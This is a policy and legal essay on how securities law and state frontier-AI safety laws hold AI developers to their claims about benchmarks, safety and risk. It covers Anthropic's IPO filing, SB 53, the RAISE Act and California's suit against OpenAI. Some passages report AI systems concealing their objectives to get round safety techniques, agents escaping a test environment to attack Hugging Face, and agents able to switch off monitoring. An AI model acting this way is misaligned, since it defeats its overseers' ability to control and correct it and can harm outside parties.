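Benchmark results, which are scores on standard sets of test problems, can mislead even though they look like the easiest claims to verify. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it disclosed in small print. LMArena later ranked the publicly released version 32nd.

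OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Four months later, Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, tested the released o3 and found that it solved about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power for the first result and had since changed the model, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Both numbers could be accurate, but an investor who heard only the higher one would have learned little about the released model.

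In these two cases outsiders could at least test the released model. Promises about safety are harder to check because they concern what happens inside the company and tend to be loosely worded. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had already dissolved the team. But the promise set no yearly schedule, so a lawyer could argue that ten months was too soon to call it broken.

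Google had a similar dispute after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published no safety report for several weeks. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a commitment to be open about safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments and had at first labelled the model experimental, so the disagreement was partly about what counts as a release.

Companies also report their own productivity. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, points out that the company published these figures three days after sending the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. By October Anthropic was reporting that daily code per engineer had exceeded 45 times the 2024 level in the third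 quarter, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Output may have grown that fast, or the figures may measure different things, since a few very heavy users can pull an average far above a typical engineer's output. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because a model can use 1,000 lines where a careful engineer would use 100.

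Even revenue depends on the choice of measure. Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue by multiplying the past 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription revenue multiplied by 12, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). For a company growing this quickly, such a figure is far above what customers have paid in any actual year. For example, multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion, while Anthropic took in about $35 billion over the previous twelve months. Investors can make this comparison because accounting rules define the underlying revenue, but no comparable rules exist for measuring how safe a model is or how much it speeds up research.

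### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up the lab's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab credited the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

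The two statements may not conflict, though an investor who heard both could fairly ask which to believe. The lab released several models between them, and something that made no measurable difference by October could have mattered by late November. AI can also contribute a great deal to a model without speeding up progress, if each further gain is harder to achieve. And there is no agreed threshold for what counts as a "major factor".

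A securities case over the difference would first need a specific statement that was false or misleading when the speaker made it. Evidence against the November remark could be an internal analysis of the same models over the same period showing that AI had contributed almost nothing. For the earlier report, it could be an unpublished measurement from before October showing a large speed-up. The speaker must also have known about the contrary evidence or recklessly ignored it, and the statement must have mattered to people trading shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising. Nothing public suggests that any of this happened.

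A change of mind isn't fraud, and courts rarely require a company to update a statement that was accurate when made. Executives therefore have a lot of room to describe the same technology differently to different audiences.

### What changes when a company sells shares to the public

Anthropic gave up some of that freedom when it went public. It filed its registration statement on October 26, amended it on November 2, priced its shares on November 18, and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Buyers normally pay for and receive their shares within about two business days of pricing, so the sale has almost certainly closed. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June.

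OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). A confidential draft creates no liability to public investors, so for now anyone OpenAI misled would have to rely mainly on Rule 10b-5 and state law.

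The main additional protection for public investors is section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It applies if a registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that SEC rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even if everyone involved was honest. In 1983 the Supreme Court called this liability "virtually absolute". The table compares private suits under section 11 with those under Rule 10b-5.

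| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any, including interviews and product launches | Only the registration statement |
| State of mind | Investor must prove scienter | Irrelevant for the company; others must prove they took reasonable care |
| Reliance on the statement | Investor must show it, though courts often presume it for listed shares | Usually not needed |
| Cause of the loss | Investor must prove the falsehood caused it | Defendant must prove something else did |
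| Price from which losses count | What the investor paid | What the investor paid, up to the offering price |

Suppose Pellam goes public with the 98% figure in its registration statement, but this time Hadley believes it because an engineer made an arithmetic mistake. Investors who sued under Rule 10b-5 would probably lose, but under section 11 Pellam would have to compensate them. Hadley would also be personally liable unless she could show that she had investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the number.

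Lawyers call this the due diligence defence. It is open to directors, the officers who sign the filing and the banks that sell the shares, but not to the company. In a 1968 case about BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, a court rejected the defence even for an outside director who had joined the board weeks earlier and relied on what colleagues told him. The WorldCom directors who paid $24.75 million of their own money faced claims under this section. A director of an AI developer who wants to rely on the defence therefore has a personal reason to ask for the internal test results before the filing takes effect.

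The sums can be very large because they grow with the offering. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50. A buyer at that price who sued over a false statement when the shares stood at $60 could claim up to $23 a share, because the law counts the loss from $83. If the holders of all 980 million shares could make that claim, the total would be up to about $22.5 billion. If Anthropic proved that $15 of the fall came from a general slump in AI stocks, $8 a share would remain, or $7.8 billion. As in a class action under Rule 10b-5, the company's current shareholders would bear most of the cost.

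Many buyers might not qualify, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that investors who sue under section 11 must trace their shares to the faulty registration statement. Tracing is usually easy in the first months after a listing, because lock-up agreements stop earlier holders from selling, so every share on the market came from the offering. Anthropic's lock-ups last up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for its founders and largest investors. But about 3.6 billion shares can be sold sooner, including up to 10% of ordinary employees' holdings from the first day. Once these mix with the 980 million from the offering, people who bought on the exchange may be unable to show which kind they own. People who bought in the offering itself can still trace their shares. They include small investors, for whom Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares,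 according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

Section 11 also covers only misstatements in the registration statement as of the date it takes effect. If Anthropic overstated the safety of a model it released next spring, people who bought its shares would still have to prove scienter (intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness) under Rule 10b-5. The founders' lock-up does little to make up for this, since it ends after a year and most detected frauds have lasted two or three.

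### Praise, opinions and forecasts

Much of what a company writes about safety, even in a registration statement, is too vague to be false. Anthropic's founders call it "a deeply values-driven organization" in their letter to prospective shareholders. Courts usually treat such language as puffery, like Hadley's "revolutionary scanner". In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had said it acted with integrity and had policies to ensure compliance. Regulators had found serious failings, but an appeals court rejected the investors' claims because it considered the statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

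A statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the day of the listing is harder to judge. He wrote that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems," taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog, thezvi, had concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, and that apart from admitting outside evaluators, it wanted the whole industry to act together.

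The two are consistent if Amodei meant that Anthropic would hold back a particular model until it passed its tests, not that it would fall behind competitors to slow the field. Investors who sued over the promise would have to show that he did not intend to keep it when he made it, or that it was misleading because of something he left out. His wording makes either difficult to show, because the promise depends on the company's "confidence", which the company itself judges. The message also came after the registration statement took effect, so section 11 does not cover it.

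Securities law protects opinions more than statements of fact, but not completely. The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company for nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful, and the government later sued it over kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still win if the speaker didn't hold the opinion, if it contained a false fact, or if leaving out facts about its basis made it misleading. The Court's example of a misleading omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

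Suppose a developer writes, "We believe our safeguards prevent serious misuse." The statement could mislead in this way if the developer had never tested the safeguards, or if its own testers had broken them the week before and nobody had fixed the problem. It probably would not mislead if one tester out of 20 had doubts, because the Court said that reasonable investors do not expect every known fact to support an opinion. Most real disputes about AI safety would fall between these cases. Anthropic has been more guarded, telling investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

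Since 1995, a safe harbour has protected listed companies from private suits over forecasts if they label them as forecasts and add meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, where investors have the least history to go on. A company going public can still use an older rule made by judges, under which specific warnings next to a forecast can stop it from being misleading. This gives its lawyers a strong reason to write long, detailed warnings. Once the company has listed, the safe harbour covers most of what it predicts about its next model.

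### Silence, and risks that have already happened

The *Macquarie* ruling on pure omissions does not limit section 11, which expressly covers the omission of facts that SEC rules require companies to disclose. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) highlights two of these rules. Item 105 requires companies to disclose the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and Item 303 requires them to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect their results. A serious security failure that a developer expected to drive away major customers could fall under either rule, but an alarming laboratory test result might fall under neither if it was unlikely to affect revenue.

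The same rules apply to the financial ties between AI companies, which may be easier for regulators to police. In the law firm's example, a technology company invests $5 billion in a start-up, which spends much of it on the investor's cloud services. The investor then reports revenue that its own money helped to create. This is legal, but shareholders need to know about it. Anthropic disclosed that it has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. Google's parent, Alphabet, was among six suppliers and partners that together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the offering.

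A warning can mislead investors if it describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook told investors that people could misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of them. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle the agency's case, without admitting or denying the allegations. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let investors sue over the same warnings. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it without a decision. Another appeals court has taken a narrower view, reasoning that investors can't infer from a warning about the future whether the event has already occurred. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so the Ninth Circuit's stricter approach is most likely to matter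 to it.

Anthropic's filing describes some risks as having already occurred. It cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended behaviour by autonomous AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It also says that in September 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets, a few of them successfully.

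A week after its first filing, Anthropic amended it to add that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold in its own safety framework for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If its data had already shown that it had crossed the threshold, "may" would have been misleading, as Facebook's "could" was. Anthropic said that it had not found any current model past the threshold and was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. That admission makes a later claim of concealment harder to prove, but investors would also want to know it.

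The SEC reviews these documents, and companies often revise drafts in response to its questions. But its staff don't test models, so the review is unlikely to catch a safety claim that is wrong. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

### How to read Anthropic's warnings

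Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28%. SpaceX used 38 pages out of more than 250, or about 15%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, says that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The comparison is also loose because SpaceX sells rockets and satellite internet as well as AI, so the content of Anthropic's risk factors is more informative than their length.

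Some of the disclosure is unusually frank. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern Anthropic acknowledges some of its own staff hold. The company told investors that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could undermine that work. Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result, which a company seeking only to reassure customers would not have disclosed.

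A good lawyer would also advise frankness, because a detailed warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that a company hid the risk. Overstating a danger seldom leads to a lawsuit, because it tends to lower the share price, so buyers of shares lose nothing. The law therefore pushes companies towards more warnings, whatever they privately believe. The State of AI argues that the prospectus changed the nature of Anthropic's statements about risk, which for five years had helped set the company apart from its competitors at little legal risk and now exposed it to liability. That liability is a good reason to take the filing more seriously than a blog post, but it doesn't show whether the warnings come from honesty or self-protection, since either would produce the same text.

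Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products by suggesting that they are dangerously good, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Some of the company's warnings do work as advertisements. An investor who reads that AI may soon dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research learns of a danger and also of a possible lead over competitors. But it is hard to see how other warnings could attract buyers, such as those that the effects of its product on mental health are not fully understood, or that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

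Mowshowitz complains of the opposite, that the filing plays down the danger. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, while the core business plan is recursive self-improvement. Public statements by people at Anthropic support him on existential risk. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and in September an employee put the odds of human extinction at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. A reader who saw only that AI "could" pose such a risk might assume it is far less likely.

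A lawsuit over the omission of Amodei's estimate would be weak, because he has stated it publicly and investors already know it. The estimate is also an opinion on a subject where experts disagree widely. Legal caution probably explains most of the 93 pages, as it does in other filings. But the specific admissions about concealment and measurement go further than caution required, and the company deserves some credit for that candour. Investors still learned less about the size of the danger from the filing, which used the word "could", than the public learned from Amodei's interviews.

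### People who own no shares

If Anthropic's warnings are accurate and one of the disasters they describe happens, investors will have little to complain about because the company told them of the risk. That disclosure won't help the people harmed. David Hsu, a professor of technology and entrepreneurship, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to pay for increasingly autonomous AI even though it admits that its safety work may not keep up. Investors can decline by not buying the shares, but the public is exposed to the result either way.

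Securities law also measures harm by changes in the share price. If a chatbot deepens the delusions of a few hundred teenagers and the price doesn't move, investors have no claim, however false the company's statements about child safety. At the other extreme, Mowshowitz remarks that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. A risk that would wipe out every investment equally gives investors no reason to choose one over another, so the usual test of materiality hardly fits the most serious danger in the filing.

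People harmed by a model have to look elsewhere, such as to ordinary liability law. A coalition of advocacy groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. That suit is at an early stage. Even if victims win in court, they may not be fully compensated, because if no insurer can cover the damage, the court may award more than the company can pay. State safety laws require some reports about serious incidents, but their main purpose is to prevent catastrophes, not to compensate victims.

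As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected" by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But Delaware law lets only shareholders enforce that duty. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, a person injured by one of Anthropic's models would need about 24,000 shares, alone or together with other shareholders, to sue over that duty.

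## What do frontier AI safety laws add?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that forbid developers of the most powerful AI models from misleading anyone, including people who own no shares, about certain dangers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

The laws concern "catastrophic risk", which all three define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An inflated benchmark score or a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would usually fall outside this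 definition.

### How a promise becomes a duty

Leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but little happened if they broke them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework now violates the law, even if nobody is hurt.

The company still writes those rules. The law requires its framework to explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it does next, but sets no thresholds. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a framework promises that outside experts will test a model's safeguards before release, releasing the model without that test would be a violation. But the same release would be lawful if the company first changed the framework to let its own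 staff do the testing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike a private suit under Rule 10b-5, a case under SB 53 does not require a sale of securities, an investor who relied on the statement, or proof of scienter. The law exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

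In the earlier example, a safeguard fails 100 times as often as its developer says. If the chief executive repeated the false figure without seeing her company's test results, investors would struggle to prove scienter. Under SB 53, her sincerity would not be enough, because the state could argue that quoting the figure without checking it was unreasonable.

The ban applies to exaggerated danger as well as exaggerated safety, and it may lead companies to say less about either. One participant in a discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban makes it safest to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk. That is a real drawback for interviews and blog posts, which are optional. But a large developer can't avoid the subject entirely, because it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model.

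New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of California's wording. The table shows the rules for large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large developers of a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Same | Same |
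| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Same, but the framework must be "in detail" | Same as California, plus an audit report |
| False statements banned | About catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | Same | Same |
| Good-faith exception | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Same | Same |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
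| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Who may sue for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (framework and audits 2028) |

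Smaller frontier developers must follow some of the same rules, including the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that has trained a frontier model but sells very little would therefore face no fine under these laws for lying about the model's dangers.

Lawmakers weakened the penalties before the laws took effect. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A California State Assembly analysis shows that SB 53 also began with a $10 million maximum and no good-faith exception.

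### What the authorities learn

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to allegations reported in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Yet SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

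Under all three laws, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack met those conditions. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked in September for advice on adding such incidents to the definition, which suggests that he saw a gap.

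Even when a developer must report an incident, the public may never learn which company was involved. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California. This reporting may help officials notice a pattern, but it won't help customers choose between developers.

The Illinois audits should reveal more. The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor must see the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and the developer must publish the audit report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. However, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

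California created standards and a register for AI auditors in September 2026 but did not require any developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company might still choose an audit, because being audited can reduce its legal liability for harm.

Outsiders are most likely to learn what happens inside an AI laboratory from its employees. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Unlike the SEC's whistleblower programme, SB 53 offers no reward for reporting.

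Large developers must also give these risk staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the staff's reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This could matter in an investor suit, because an executive who received a warning will find it hard to claim later that she knew nothing about the problem.

### What a violation would cost

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $62,500 a minute. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation therefore equals about 16 minutes of revenue at that rate, and less than eight minutes at the company's third-quarter pace.

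Comparing the penalties with the possible gain is more useful. A claim that raised Anthropic's share price by 1% at its public offering would have brought in $813 million. If the state were certain to discover the lie, it would need to prove 813 separate violations to remove that gain. With a one-in-three chance of discovery, it would need to prove about 2,440. The laws do not explain how to count violations, so a false claim repeated in ten documents might be one violation or ten.

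The company pays the penalties, and none of the three laws sets a fine for an executive who misleads the public. A chief executive who owns 1% of the shares bears $10,000 of a $1 million penalty.

The European Union ties its fines to a company's size. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission has had this power only since August 2, 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line, so there has been little time for a case.

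Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A 3% fine on that sum alone would be about $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum. But with a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected fine would be about $330 million, less than half the $813 million gain. The Commission can fine a provider for giving it misleading information, but the AI Act has no equivalent of SB 53's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

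Defenders of small penalties can reply that a company would lose more from the other consequences of a violation than from the fine. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price, so a 1% fall in the share price after a violation became public would cost shareholders $15 billion. A chief executive with 1% of the shares would lose $150 million. Business customers might cancel contracts, and investors could use the state's evidence in their own suits.

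The large reputation losses that Karpoff and colleagues found give this reply some support. But those companies had deceived their own investors. If a safety violation mainly endangers people who don't do business with the company, it may harm the company's reputation as little as pollution does. A bank that uses an AI model to write software may keep using it even if the developer skipped a bioweapons test. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would also still have to prove scienter, which a violation of SB 53 does not establish.

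The reputational threat is probably much stronger than the fine, but it depends on someone finding out. Confidential incident reports therefore add little to that threat, while the published Illinois audits could add more.

### Which models the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model by the computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, or basic arithmetical steps. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

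The laws still cover Anthropic, because training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Kaplan's "most" implies that at least one Claude model crossed it. Later training of the same model also counts toward the threshold. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations to build a model and another 4 × 10^25 to improve it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the laws would cover the improved version.

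But many of the duties apply model by model. For a Claude model below the computing threshold, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a risk report or to tell the state about a critical incident. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not cover claims about that model alone, however capable it is. The ban would still cover general claims about the safety of all the company's models, and securities and consumer law apply regardless of the threshold.

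California's whistleblower rules are broader. They protect risk staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including those below the threshold. The Illinois law uses the narrower definition throughout, so an employee there who reports a danger from a smaller model may have to rely on general whistleblower law.

At 10^25 operations, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. A model between that threshold and California's higher one could therefore need a risk assessment in Europe but not in California.

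Computing power was a reasonable proxy for danger when adding more of it was the main way to improve a model. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing, and the threshold will miss more of them. Outsiders also have trouble applying the threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify a new one. The legislature would then decide whether to change the law.

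### SB 53's first year

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had promised in its framework to give models with this rating safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

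In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on proxy measures. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led international rankings for working independently, and that the company should have clarified the rules before the release.

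SB 53's good-faith exception would only partly protect OpenAI. It applies to statements, so it might cover what the company said about its compliance, but it doesn't apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required. The state would also need to show that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no SB 53 penalty over the release has become public.

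The larger case followed the Hugging Face attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and ignored signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of those incidents involved attacks on outsiders.

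OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta bases his two claims on older laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. Unfair competition includes misleading the public on any subject, so he does not have to show that OpenAI's statements concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. He can also ask the court to change how the company operates and to make it give up its profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

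The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the number of violations can be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted the brochures and other marketing materials separately. The older law could therefore lead to larger penalties for a claim that reaches millions of people.

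The named defendants are two OpenAI organisations, though the state can add others later. In a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. If the suit succeeds, Altman will be liable under general consumer law, even though he could not be fined under the new safety laws.

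California's suit could discourage other developers from being candid, because it draws evidence from what OpenAI told investigators and published about its own models, including a report that its agents could switch off monitoring. Bonta would answer that secrecy is worse for OpenAI, since he also accuses the company of leaving detailed questions unanswered. He has said his office is looking "very closely" at Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*.

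A year is too short to judge whether SB 53 has made companies more honest. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California still has to settle basics such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. Judged by that purpose, the missing information about the Hugging Face attack is a more serious failing than the lack of fines.

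### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but it can direct federal agencies to challenge one in court or propose national rules that would replace it. Congress removed a ban on state AI regulation from a bill in 2025, and 36 attorneys general opposed a later attempt to add similar language to a defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

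Congress has not since passed a law that displaces the three state statutes. All three would let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but as of September 2026 no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the leaders of several large AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with Trump that month. The standards do not override state law. They could add to a company's legal risk, because an attorney general can later call a public promise of "robust internal controls" deceptive.

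## How could disclosure rules make overstatement unprofitable?

The state safety laws cap their fines at a few million dollars and impose them on the company, so an executive who makes a false claim pays almost nothing. Lawmakers, regulators and boards have other tools, which affect different parts of what the executive expects to gain or lose by making the claim.

Suppose Carol Dunmore runs Aldwick, a listed developer of frontier models, and holds $500 million of its shares. She announces that Aldwick's safeguard against helping to make weapons fails once in a million attempts, although her staff have measured a failure rate of once in 10,000. The shares rise by 2%, so she gains $10 million. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the lie stops paying only if discovery would cost her $30 million:

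break-even sanction = gain / chance of detection = $10 million / (1/3) = $30 million

The $30 million includes any gain she has to give back, and it applies if she pays at once with her own money. If an insurer covered half, the sanction would have to be $60 million.

A fall in the share price could impose this loss without a legal penalty. On the averages that Karpoff and colleagues found, exposure would wipe out the $10 million and another $30.8 million if Dunmore still held all her shares. But the companies they studied had falsified their accounts. If Aldwick's customers care little about a safeguard that protects strangers, its shares may fall only to their price before the overstatement. Dunmore could also sell before the exposure. Other sanctions may therefore have to impose much of the $30 million loss.

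### Making silence as costly as lying

Dunmore may be able to protect the same $10 million without lying. If investors already assume that the safeguard works, and would mark the shares down by 2% if they learned the truth, she only has to stay silent. A pure omission cannot support a private claim under Rule 10b-5, so a heavier penalty for false statements alone would encourage her to say less.

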